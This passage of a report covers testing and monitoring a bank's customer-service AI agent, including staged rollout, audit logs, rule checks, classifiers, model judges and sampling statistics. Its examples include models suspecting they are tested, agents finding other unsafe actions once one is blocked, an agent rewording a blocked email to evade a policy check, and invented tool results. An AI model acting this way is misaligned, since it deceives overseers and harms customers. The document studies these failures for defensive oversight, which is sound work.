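Repeated runs also help when choosing a supplier. Cao ran all 555 customer-management tasks three times because Gemini 3.8 Flash had beaten Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks in the first round, a lead that could have been due to chance.

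None of these figures measures how often an agent causes harm. An agent that gives up and transfers the customer to a member of staff has failed the task but may not have hurt anyone. The bank should record such failures separately from wrong refunds and false confirmations, or it may favor an agent that never gives up.

### Why results may not carry over

Simulated customers tend to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. A typical simulator gave its full name,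 email address, order number and order date at once, while a person might write only that she needed help with a return. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role.

Better instructions for the simulator seem to be of limited help. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score for resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *AutoSim* (2026) found a similar problem with simulated users of a search tool, who wrote 37.5 words per message while real users wrote 12.8. Instructions to be terse changed the surface statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

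Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, some easy and some hard. The bank could pay people who have been in arrears to try its repayment tool on a test account, though they would still be playing a part, with no rent money at stake. Their verdicts also wouldn't settle whether the agent had done well, so the bank needs to check the account as well as ask the customer. In the τ-bench study, participants rated a third of the conversations that passed the automatic check as unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 71% of those that failed it as successful.

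The mix of requests also changes. Suppose 4% of the bank's 500 weekly repayment plans are harmful, making up 20 of its 100 harmful conversations. In January, after the Christmas spending, requests for plans triple while total traffic stays the same. The agent is no worse at any task, but the number of harmful conversations rises to about 138 and the overall rate rises from 0.2% to 0.28%. Testing on October's conversations would not have predicted this increase.

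Some models also suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model that considers this may not act on it, but a deployer cannot tell from the test alone. The bank can remove obvious clues, such as customers called "Test User 14" and accounts with only a few days of history. Silent running removes more clues because the messages and accounts are real, but a tool that never carries out a request could still reveal the test to the model.

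### What the first live customers reveal

One per cent of the bank's traffic is 500 conversations a week. If 0.2% of conversations are harmful, the bank should expect one harmful conversation a week, and 37% of weeks will have none. If the rate were twice as high, 14% of weeks would still have none, so a first week without any is only weak evidence that the rate is low.

The estimate improves as the bank widens the agent's share. The last column below gives the 95% range for the true rate if harmful conversations turn up exactly as often as expected:

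| Share of traffic, for four weeks | Conversations | Harmful, if the rate is 0.2% | Rates the result cannot rule out |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2,000 | 4 | 0.05% to 0.51% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.12% to 0.31% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 80 | 0.16% to 0.25% |

After a month at 1%, the bank's baseline for harm is still a range whose upper end is ten times its lower end. Common events are much easier to estimate. If the agent transfers 20% of customers to staff, the bank can estimate that figure to within about 3.5 percentage points from a single week of data. It can therefore set control limits (the range within which a stable measure normally varies) for transfers long before it can set them for harm.

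The small stage is useful because staff can read every conversation. At five minutes each, 500 conversations take about 42 hours, roughly one person's working week. At 5% of traffic, reading them all takes more than 200 hours a week, and beyond that most deployers will have to estimate the rate of harmful conversations from samples. Reading every conversation also tests the automated check. With a false positive rate of 1%, the check would raise about 20 false alarms in four weeks, enough to estimate that rate roughly. Its recall would remain almost unknown because there would be only about four harmful conversations.

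The bank should assign customers to the agent at random. If it sends only simple requests, or only customers who volunteer, the baseline will apply only to those cases. Random assignment also makes the customers who still deal with staff a fair comparison group. If failed payments rise in both groups, the agent is probably not the cause.

Before the first live conversation, the bank should write down its criteria for sending the agent more traffic. It might move from 1% to 5% of traffic if staff find no more than eight harmful conversations in the first 2,000. An agent with a true rate of 0.2%, which is what the bank expects, would pass 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would almost never pass. But an agent at 0.4% would pass 59% of the time, so the first step mainly guards against agents that are far more harmful than expected. At 5% of traffic, a limit of 30 harmful conversations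 in 10,000 would stop the 0.4% agent about 94% of the time, but by then it would have harmed around 40 more people. The bank can only get this information by exposing customers to the agent, so it should have a way to compensate those harmed in place from the first day.

Whatever the count, the bank should halt the expansion if the agent gives a stranger access to an account even once. Repayment plans need a slower timetable, since at 1% of traffic the agent would set up only five a week, and a second missed instalment takes about eight weeks to show. The bank could expand refunds and date changes first while staff continue to approve every repayment plan. If the bank rewrites the prompt in week three, the count should start again, because the results from the first two weeks came from a different agent.

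### The FCA's AI Live Testing

UK financial firms can apply to do some of this work with the regulator's support, through the FCA's AI Live Testing. Towers (2026), head of the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, writes in *AI Live Testing* that it is for firms with mature proofs of concept that are close to launch. Applicants must also show a material use of AI that is relevant to financial services (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA applications for AI Live Testing are now open*, 2025).

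Firms go through a discovery phase, then validate their testing framework, then test the system itself, with help from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing. The FCA looks at the whole system, including where the firm will use it, the main risks there, the role of humans and the controls on inputs and outputs. Towers argues that the risks and benefits of AI make sense only in the context of a specific use. A bank that had already completed a risk table and run its own tests would arrive with much of this material.

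The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each. The first began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second started testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. Its eight firms include Barclays, Experian and UBS, and the uses being tested include payments made by agents (FCA, 2026).

The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027, so nobody outside the programme can yet judge how well it works. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the programme and partly from the FCA's supervision of other firms.

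## What to record, and how automated checks read it

Once the agent is live, the bank can judge a conversation only from what its software recorded at the time, and a chat transcript is not enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that are only logged from actions that someone could reconstruct. If the log records only that the agent queried the account database, without the query or the data returned, nobody can tell what information the agent had when it acted.

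They also prove that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, no matter how many events the log holds. Suppose the bank refunds at most one late fee per customer per year. If the log holds the amount of each refund but not the date of the customer's last one, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule.

### The record of one conversation

For the customer who wanted her payment date moved and her £12 fee refunded, a usable record would look like this:

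| What to record | In this conversation | What it helps someone work out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, with times | Her request and the agent's replies | What she asked for and what the agent told her |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | A request to refund £12 to her card, and the payment software's confirmation | Whether the agent did what it told her it had done |
| Failed and blocked attempts | A first refund request that the software rejected | Whether the agent kept trying until something worked |
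| Versions of the model, prompt and policy | Prompt 41, with the late-fee rules of 1 October | Which other customers may have met the same fault |
| Results of checks | A harm score of 0.12, and the version of the check | Whether a check missed the problem or someone ignored a flag |
| Interventions | A clerk approved the refund at 14:07 | Who made the decision |
| Later events | Her next payment cleared and she did not complain | Whether the outcome was good |

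Logs often leave out failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, rewrites it after a policy check blocks the first version, and gets a person's approval for the second. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or reworded a blocked email to get around the policy.

The record should also include the agent's permissions at the time, because they can change. A refund limit that is £200 now may have been £100 in March. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) list permissions among the things a log can capture, and conclude from 90 studies that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can help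 an engineer find the cause of a fault, but the written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action, so the tool calls are better evidence.

These records usually sit in several systems, and participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops found logging across distributed infrastructure difficult. The practical remedy is to give each interaction a number and attach it to every payment, plan and complaint that follows, so that a missed instalment in February can be traced back to a conversation in December.

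The bank also has to protect the log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The bank can use storage that accepts new entries but no edits. It can also store a code with each entry, calculated from the previous entry, so that later changes can be detected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends such measures because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

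Common logging formats are still being developed. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity, still listed its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as "Development" in April 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, reached its final draft this spring. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, links the ISO/IEC standard to the record-keeping requirements in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act and notes that the standard was not yet final in June.

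### Early and late signals

Some signs of trouble appear during the conversation or within a day. A tool call fails, or the customer repeats a question, asks for a human, or returns the next morning about the same fee. These early signs are plentiful but ambiguous. Later signs, such as a complaint, a decision that staff reverse, a missed payment, or arrears, take weeks to appear but are much closer to the harm itself.

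Late signals are slow because they depend on what happens to the customer after the agent's decision. A second missed instalment takes about eight weeks to show, and in that time the bank's agent sets up 4,000 repayment plans, all of which may contain the same fault. A complaint also takes time, because the customer has to spot the error, perhaps on her next statement, and decide it is worth pursuing, and then the bank has to investigate.

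The delay also distorts comparisons. At the end of November, that month's plans will tend to look better than October's because they have had less time to fail. The bank should compare plans of the same age, for example by counting missed instalments in the first eight weeks of each.

Early signals can be misleading. A customer who believes a wrong answer doesn't ask again, and requests for a human will fall if the agent makes it harder to reach one. Once late signals arrive, the bank can check the early ones against them. If customers who repeated a question went on to miss instalments 12% of the time, against 4% for everyone else, repeated questions are worth watching. If the two rates are the same, repeated questions mostly measure how clearly the agent writes. Customer surveys have their own bias. One of Rao and colleagues' participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys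 unless they are unhappy.

### Privacy

A complete record of a conversation about debt can include details of the user's income, rent, health and marriage. UK data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. Removing the user's name may not make the record anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help outsiders identify the user.

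Default settings may record too little. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a count of the words going into the model, but makes recording the messages themselves opt-in. Without the messages, a bank could not reconstruct the late-fee conversation, but recording them would mean storing everything the customer typed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests masking sensitive fields in tool inputs, but masking can remove a field that a check depends on. If the bank hides incomes and rents, nobody can tell whether a repayment plan was affordable. The bank would do better to replace names, addresses and card numbers with codes in the copy that checks and reviewers read, leave the amounts visible, and store the key to the codes elsewhere.

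The bank has to keep transcripts until the late signals have arrived. If it deleted them after 30 days, it would lose every repayment conversation before the second instalment fell due. It might keep full transcripts for six months, or longer if a complaint is open, and after that keep only the tool calls, amounts, versions and outcome. The law sets no fixed retention period, so the bank has to write down its reasons for the one it chooses.

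Reviewers should be able to open only the conversations assigned to them, and the system should record each time anyone opens one. Sending transcripts to an outside company's model for checking is also a disclosure, and the bank should assess it as one.

### Three kinds of check

A fixed rule tests an exact condition. For example, the bank might block any late-fee refund that differs from the fee charged, or flag any message that tells a customer her payment date has moved if the account software never confirmed the change.

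Very simple rules can work well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations and applied a rule that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change happened. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations. The rule flagged all 11 of these in which the agent had made a change that policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel.

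The rule flagged only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the labellers found that the agent's decision to change something, or not to, was wrong in some way. In most of the 29 it missed, the agent was right to make a change but got the content or timing wrong. For example, the rule would not flag a refund of £21 that should have been £12. Someone also has to specify in advance when a change is right, which at a bank often depends on the customer's history.

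Another weakness of rules that examine one action at a time is that a blocked agent may find a different unsafe way to reach its goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. The agents then found other unsafe methods, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. This is one study, and the survey gives most of its main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

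A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Staff might label 5,000 past conversations by whether the customer was in financial difficulty, and engineers would then train a small model to score new conversations between 0 and 1. The model could flag "I've been juggling things since they cut my hours", which a keyword list would miss. The bank chooses the score at which a conversation is flagged, and a lower threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. Classifiers need little compute to run, but their scores come without explanations, and they can fail on conversations unlike those in their training data, such as questions about a new product.

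The third kind of check uses a language model as a judge. The model receives the messages, the tool calls and a written standard, and returns a verdict with an explanation. For repayment plans, one line of the standard might read: "Fail the conversation if the instalments ignore a debt that the customer mentioned." The bank can revise the standard in an afternoon without collecting new training data. However, a judge is slower and costs more per conversation than the other two checks, and its verdicts can change with small differences in wording.

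### A cheap stage before a costly one

A deployer can combine these checks so that the expensive one reads only doubtful cases. Suppose the bank runs a classifier on every conversation and sets its cut-off low, so that it passes on 90% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. A model judge reads those and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
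|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All conversations in a week | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |
| Passed to the judge | 90 | 2,495 | 2,585 |
| Flagged by the judge | 81 | 250 | 331 |

The judge reads about 5% of the traffic. The bank finds 81 harmful conversations among 331 flags, compared with 80 among 579 for the single check described earlier.

The ten harmful conversations that the classifier clears never reach the judge, so a better judge would not catch them. The bank also has to measure the judge's errors on the conversations the classifier sends it. The judge is more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the classifier has already flagged it, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary conversations would be too low.

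A similar arrangement can work live. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, software that inspects each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds, too short for a customer to notice. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the bank would get about 126 false alarms a week if it used Aegis on 10,500 refunds, date changes and plans, the most it would need to check. With only 48 attacks tested, Aegis could still miss up to roughly 6% of similar attacks, and its miss rate for other kinds of attack could be higher. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also screens actions, using a two-stage classifier.

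### How to measure a check

To evaluate a check, people have to label conversations and compare their labels with its flags. A random sample is a poor place to start because 1,000 of the bank's conversations would include only about two harmful ones, which is too few to estimate recall.

The bank therefore needs a set with many failures, drawn from complaints, reversed decisions, red-team tests and careful reading of live conversations. It must not fill the set with cases that the check itself flagged, because measured recall would then be near 100% no matter how many failures the check misses. It should sample harmless cases at random from live traffic, since hand-picked ones tend to be too easy.

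If the check flags 160 of 200 harmful conversations, its recall is 80%, with a 95% range of about 74% to 85%. If the set had only 20 harmful conversations and the check flagged 16, the range would be 58% to 92%. Estimating the false positive rate takes even more cases. Four false alarms among 400 harmless conversations give a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%. At the bank's volume, that means 200 to 1,300 false alarms a week. With 40 false alarms among 4,000 harmless conversations, the range narrows to between 370 and 680 a week.

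A check's precision will be lower in live traffic than on such a set, because harm is far rarer there. If a check catches 160 of 200 harmful conversations in the set and wrongly flags 4 of 400 harmless ones, 98% of its flags on the set are correct, but only 14% would be correct at the bank.

The labels themselves need testing. At least two people should label the same conversations separately, and the bank should measure their agreement beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

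kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in 80 conversations with an ordering agent. They agreed on 90% of the conversations. Because defects were rare, two people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on 74%, so kappa was only 0.61. One labeller found 15 defects and the other found 9. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one person had caught a real defect that the other missed.

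Some standards are too vague for people to apply consistently. Im's labellers agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of conversations, so they met to settle the criterion and tried again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still just 0.31. None of the study's four automated methods did better than answering "compliant" every time. If the bank's own staff reach a kappa of only 0.31, the bank should rewrite the standard before giving it to a model.

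Labellers can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), three people labelled 100 records of agents' work with high agreement (0.88). Their reference texts described each task but didn't give the right answer. A program that recalculated the right answer from the tools disagreed with the majority label in 18 cases. On inspection, the program was right in 16 of these and the other two were ambiguous. The bank's labellers therefore need to see the account as well as the chat.

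As with the agent itself, the bank should set the judge's pass mark before testing. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepted a judge only if its kappa with human labels was at least 0.70 and people rejected no more than 15% of its flags. The judge had to meet both conditions on the examples its developers had used and on a second set kept aside, and only two candidate models did. Each set had only 30 items, so these two passes are fairly uncertain.

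### How accurate model judges are

Model judges do well when the question is narrow and they are given the evidence. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge using detailed criteria agreed with a person on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. In *SecRespond* (2026), three judges' scores were within one point of a security expert's 98% of the time. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on specific questions, such as which files an agent had read, but judges struggled to follow a long log from start to finish and decide whether the agent had obeyed its instructions.

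Customer service tends to involve the harder kind of question. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring of the final database in only 56.2% of conversations. It was consistently lenient, passing work that the human labellers failed in an estimated 40% of all conversations and failing work that they passed in about 2%. It passed all 11 forbidden changes, perhaps because the conversations ended politely, and it still passed them when the airline's or shop's policy was added to its instructions.

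A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct. Eleven cases are few, and one of the two labellers was Im, but rejecting nearly three-quarters of correct conversations would be a problem for a bank.

Zhang and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the ordering agent, found that the agent's built-in check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in a larger one. The conversations were computer-generated and deliberately difficult. Most of the missed problems spanned several turns, such as an item in the basket that the customer never ordered.

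Their data suggest that the problem lay mainly in the software around the judge, although their title blames the judge itself. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected fault. Its scoring form had boxes only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 notes about baskets and order confirmations went under brand voice. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests. Statisticians can correct a flag rate for a check's known errors, but not if the check never flags anything. The bank could catch this sort of fault by feeding in a known bad conversation every week and seeing whether a flag reaches a person.

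A judge can also flag too much. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, caught between 95% and 100% of the unsafe cases that a person had identified, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were right. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt on the same records, and agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

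Im cites earlier research showing that judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and the output of their own model. More recently, *SecRespond* found little favouritism by judges towards their own model's output, and Gurram found GPT-4o slightly more lenient towards its own work in a small sample. A deployer can't infer from these results which way its own judge will err, so it has to measure the judge's errors. It can make errors less likely by replacing a broad question, such as "Did the agent treat the customer well?", with several narrow ones, such as whether the agent asked about other debts before it proposed instalments.

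### A cheap monitor compared with chance

Gurram also tested whether a check could work without a model. The study covers 33,583 records of 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A program scores the records by checking whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, left the right final state and reported values that the tools had returned.

The results depended heavily on the scoring method. An earlier method, which counted an answer as correct if it shared certain words with a reference text, gave Gemini-2.0-Flash a score of 63.4%, while the program gave it 5.6%. The model rarely ran a tool. It wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the surrounding software accepted the answer without running the request. Invented tool results, which arose largely in this way, appeared in between 0% and 42.5% of records across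 the 13 agents.

In a second experiment, Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three model judges scored the same pairs and registered a rise of only 2.5 points.

The monitor read each record as the agent worked. It withheld the answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It also logged words that suggested uncertainty but did not act on them. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per record, while the models took 3.6 seconds.

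At first sight it worked:

| Agent | Answers withheld | Wrong answers without the monitor | With the monitor | If withheld at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

Wrong answers fell for every agent in the table, but withholding answers at random would also reduce them. If a share *w* of answers is wrong and the monitor withholds a share *a* at random, the wrong share falls to *w* × (1 − *a*). For GPT-4o-mini that is 55.8% × 0.665, or 37.1%, so random withholding would account for about 19 points of the 23-point drop. For the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the monitor picked out wrong answers no better than chance. Of the Qwen2.5-7B answers it let through, 30% were right, compared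 with 45% without the monitor.

The figures for the open-weight models are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on the word-matching method, which agreed with human labels no better than chance. Labels that poor could make a good monitor look random. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more convincing because Gurram rescored it with the program. On 475 tasks, the monitor withheld 186 answers. The agent had got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong in its run without the monitor, whereas a random selection of the same size would be expected to include 130 such tasks. Some of that gap comes from variation between runs, but nothing in it suggests that the monitor picked out wrong answers better than chance. Gurram has withdrawn the claim in earlier versions of the study that the monitor reduced invented answers on every tool-calling model.

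All the models are old and the tools were simulated. The agents also had to guess the names of the arguments each tool required, which caused many of the failed calls that the monitor relied on. When Gurram supplied the names, the failed-call rule fired on only 2.7% of records. It was no more likely to fire on runs with a wrong but valid argument than on ordinary runs, because such calls execute normally. At the bank, a refund to the wrong card would also execute normally. A rule comparing the card in the tool call with the card in the customer's message would check for that error directly.

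The arithmetic applies to any check that hands customers to staff. If the bank transferred 30% of conversations at random, its agent would harm 70 customers a week instead of 100, and staff would have 15,000 extra conversations to handle. If a check transferred the same number, but the agent would have harmed 80 of those customers rather than 30, that would be good evidence that the check can distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. The bank can estimate how many harmful conversations a check catches by first running it without transferring anyone, and having people label some of the conversations it would have transferred and some it would have let through.

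### How checks decay

If another company hosts the model used as a judge, an update can change its verdicts overnight, so a check that passed its test in October may be much worse by March even if its operator has changed nothing. Im's results show how much two models can differ. With the policy in the instructions, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 55 correct conversations and all 11 forbidden changes, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed 40 of the 55 and all 11. A bank that switched from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.6 Sol would see its flag rate rise sharply although its agent had not changed. It should keep the judge on a fixed version where the supplier allows this, and run the old and new judges side by side on its labelled set and on a week of live conversations before it switches.

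A policy change can also make a check out of date. If the bank starts refunding two late fees a year and nobody updates the judge's written standard, the judge will flag correct refunds and pass wrongful refusals. It could still score well on the labelled set, because those labels also reflect the old policy. Whoever changes a policy should have to list the checks and labels that depend on it.

Changes elsewhere in the software can break a check without warning. One safeguard in Im's study read only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation the order's status began at character 950, so the safeguard could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. A routine update that lengthened the bank's account records could cause the same fault.

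The agent and its judge may also make the same mistakes, particularly if both use the same model. If the model misreads the late-fee rule, the agent will refuse refunds that customers are owed and the judge will approve the refusals, so the flag rate will stay low. Using a judge from another developer helps, but models trained on similar text can still share errors. A stronger safeguard is a check that uses different evidence, such as a fixed rule that reads the fee and the refund history directly from the account.

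## Checking every interaction compared with checking a sample

Software can check all 50,000 of the hypothetical bank's weekly conversations, while people can read only a small share of them. A person with the customer's account open can catch errors that software misses, so the bank has to decide how to divide the work between software and people.

### What a 2% sample finds

Suppose staff read 2% of the traffic, or 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a week, which takes about 83 hours. If 0.2% of conversations are harmful, they should expect to find two harmful ones. The chance that they find none is (1 − 0.002)^1,000, or 13.5%. In roughly one week out of seven, staff would find no harmful conversations even though the agent had harmed 100 customers.

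Rarer failures are much harder to find this way. A fault that harms one customer in 10,000 affects five people a week at the bank, and in 90% of weeks the sample includes none of them. Each has a 2% chance of being sampled, so on average staff don't read about a case until the fault has harmed fifty customers, about ten weeks after it began.

The sample also gives a rough estimate of the harm rate. Two harmful conversations in 1,000 are consistent with any true rate from about 0.02% to 0.72%, or 12 to 361 customers a week. If the bank adds up 13 weeks of samples and finds 26 harmful conversations, the range narrows to 0.13% to 0.29%, provided the agent didn't change during those weeks.

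The precision of this estimate depends on how many conversations staff read, and hardly at all on their share of the traffic. A company with five million conversations a week would learn as much about its harm rate from reading 1,000 of them as the bank does, though that is only 0.02% of its traffic. The share matters when the aim is to find and compensate the harmed customers. Staff who read 2% of conversations find about two of the 100 harmed customers each week, and the other 98 get nothing unless they complain or the bank finds them another way.

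### Choosing which conversations to read

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average over many weeks it is neither too high nor too low. It also doesn't depend on anyone having predicted how the agent would fail. A reviewer who notices that the agent gave a bereaved customer the wrong form can record it as harm even if no rule or classifier covers it.

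A sample can easily stop being random. If the software draws only from conversations marked "resolved", it leaves out customers who gave up halfway. If reviewers are allowed to skip long conversations, they will tend to skip the complicated ones, where the agent is more likely to go wrong. The bank should use software to draw the sample from the full list of interactions and require staff to read every conversation selected.

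Random selection also spends most of the reading time on routine requests. About 500 of the bank's weekly conversations set up repayment plans, and 20 of those are harmful. A 2% random sample would include about ten repayment conversations and usually no harmful ones. In stratified sampling, the bank divides its traffic into groups (strata) and chooses how many conversations to read from each. It could read 200 repayment conversations and 800 others, and would expect to find about eight harmful cases in the first group and one in the second.

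The bank can't just divide the nine cases by 1,000, because that would give a rate of 0.9%, more than four times the true one. Staff read two-fifths of the repayment conversations, so each harmful one they found represents 2.5 in the full traffic. The one they found among the other conversations represents about 62. The estimated total is 8 × 2.5 + 1 × 62, or 82 harmful conversations, a rate of 0.16%. This overall estimate is about as uncertain as one from a simple random sample of the same size. But the bank now also knows that the rate for repayment plans is between 2% and 8%, which it couldn't have learned from the ten or so repayment conversations in a simple random sample.

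Risk-weighted sampling gives riskier conversations a higher chance of selection. The bank might select 20% of conversations in which the instalments leave the customer with less than £50 a month, and 1% of questions about opening hours. To estimate the total, it counts a harmful case as 5 if the chance of selection was 20%, and as 100 if it was 1%. This method finds more harm for the same reading time, but a single harmful conversation about opening hours would double the bank's estimate in a typical week. The bank must also give every conversation some chance of selection and record that chance. If supervisors just pick conversations that look worrying, they may find plenty of harm, but the bank can't use those cases to calculate how often harm occurs overall.

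### What full coverage adds

The share of harmed customers that monitoring finds is its coverage multiplied by its recall. Staff who read 2% of conversations and never make a mistake find 2% of the harm. A check that runs on every conversation but recognises only one in ten harmful ones finds 10%, as long as someone reads the flags. The check described at the start, with 80% recall, finds 80%.

This advantage is greatest for rare failures that the check can detect. If a fault harms five customers a week and the check catches each case with 80% probability, it will almost certainly flag at least one that week, whereas the 2% sample has a 10% chance. But recall is an average over many kinds of harm, and it may be zero for a new kind. A check for incorrect refunds would miss all five cases if the fault were a misleading statement about credit records.

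Full coverage can also help with needs that customers don't report. Aveni's *Is 2% Sampling Still Acceptable Under Consumer Duty?* cites a 2025 FCA review, which found that only 42% of vulnerable consumers had told any financial services provider about their circumstances. (Aveni sells software for monitoring customer conversations.) The bank can't place the other 58% in a stratum for vulnerable customers, but a classifier run on every conversation might detect a mention of a hospital stay. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* notes that the regulator has described as good practice a tool that searches call recordings for such signs.

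The drawback is that 499 of the check's 579 weekly flags are false alarms, because its false positive rate is 1%. The flag rate is 579 out of 50,000, or 1.16%, nearly six times the true harm rate of 0.2%. A manager who read the flag rate as the harm rate would think the agent was harming 579 customers a week.

### Correcting the flag rate

If the bank knows the check's error rates, it can work back from the flag rate to the true rate. Flags come from two sources. The check flags harmful conversations at a rate equal to its recall, and harmless ones at a rate equal to its false positive rate:

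flag rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flag rate − false positive rate = true rate × (recall − false positive rate)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the bank, this is (1.158% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

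The correction works in this example because we know the exact error rates. Suppose the false positive rate has risen to 1.2% without anyone noticing, perhaps because the bank has launched a product that the check handles badly. The check now raises 679 flags. The bank still subtracts 1%, so its corrected estimate becomes 0.45%, although the agent is harming no more people than before. If the bank had decided to suspend repayment plans at an estimated rate of 0.4%, it would suspend them unnecessarily. If the false positive rate had instead fallen to 0.8%, the corrected estimate would be −0.05%, which is impossible.

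An error in recall changes the estimate much less. If the check catches 70% of harmful conversations and the bank assumes 80%, the estimate falls only from 0.2% to 0.17%. The false positive rate matters more because it applies to 49,900 harmless conversations, so a tiny change in it produces as many flags as all the harmful conversations do.

Measuring the false positive rate accurately enough is close to impossible. If staff label 4,000 harmless conversations and find 40 false alarms, the corrected harm rate could still be anything from zero to 0.53%. They would have to label about 950,000 harmless conversations, or 19 weeks of the bank's entire traffic, to measure the false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points. Reading 4,000 random conversations and counting the harmful ones would tell staff more than labelling 4,000 harmless ones. They would expect to find eight harmful conversations,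 which gives a range of 0.09% to 0.39%.

A bank can still use the raw flag rate as an early sign that something has changed, because the rate is available quickly and is based on many conversations. It shouldn't report that figure, even after correcting it, as the number of customers harmed.

### Reading the flags and some of the rest

The bank can avoid most of this problem by having people read every flag, which takes about 48 hours a week. If they judge correctly, they find the 80 harmful conversations and dismiss the 499 false alarms, so the false positive rate no longer affects the estimate.

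It is uncertain how much harm the check missed. If its recall is 80%, the 80 confirmed cases imply a total of 100. If staff have measured recall on 200 known harmful conversations and found a range of 74% to 85%, the total is between 94 and 108. That range may be too narrow, because the 200 conversations came from failures that someone had already found through complaints, red-team tests or other means, and the check may do worse on failures that nobody has found. If it catches only half of the harm in live traffic, the total is 160.

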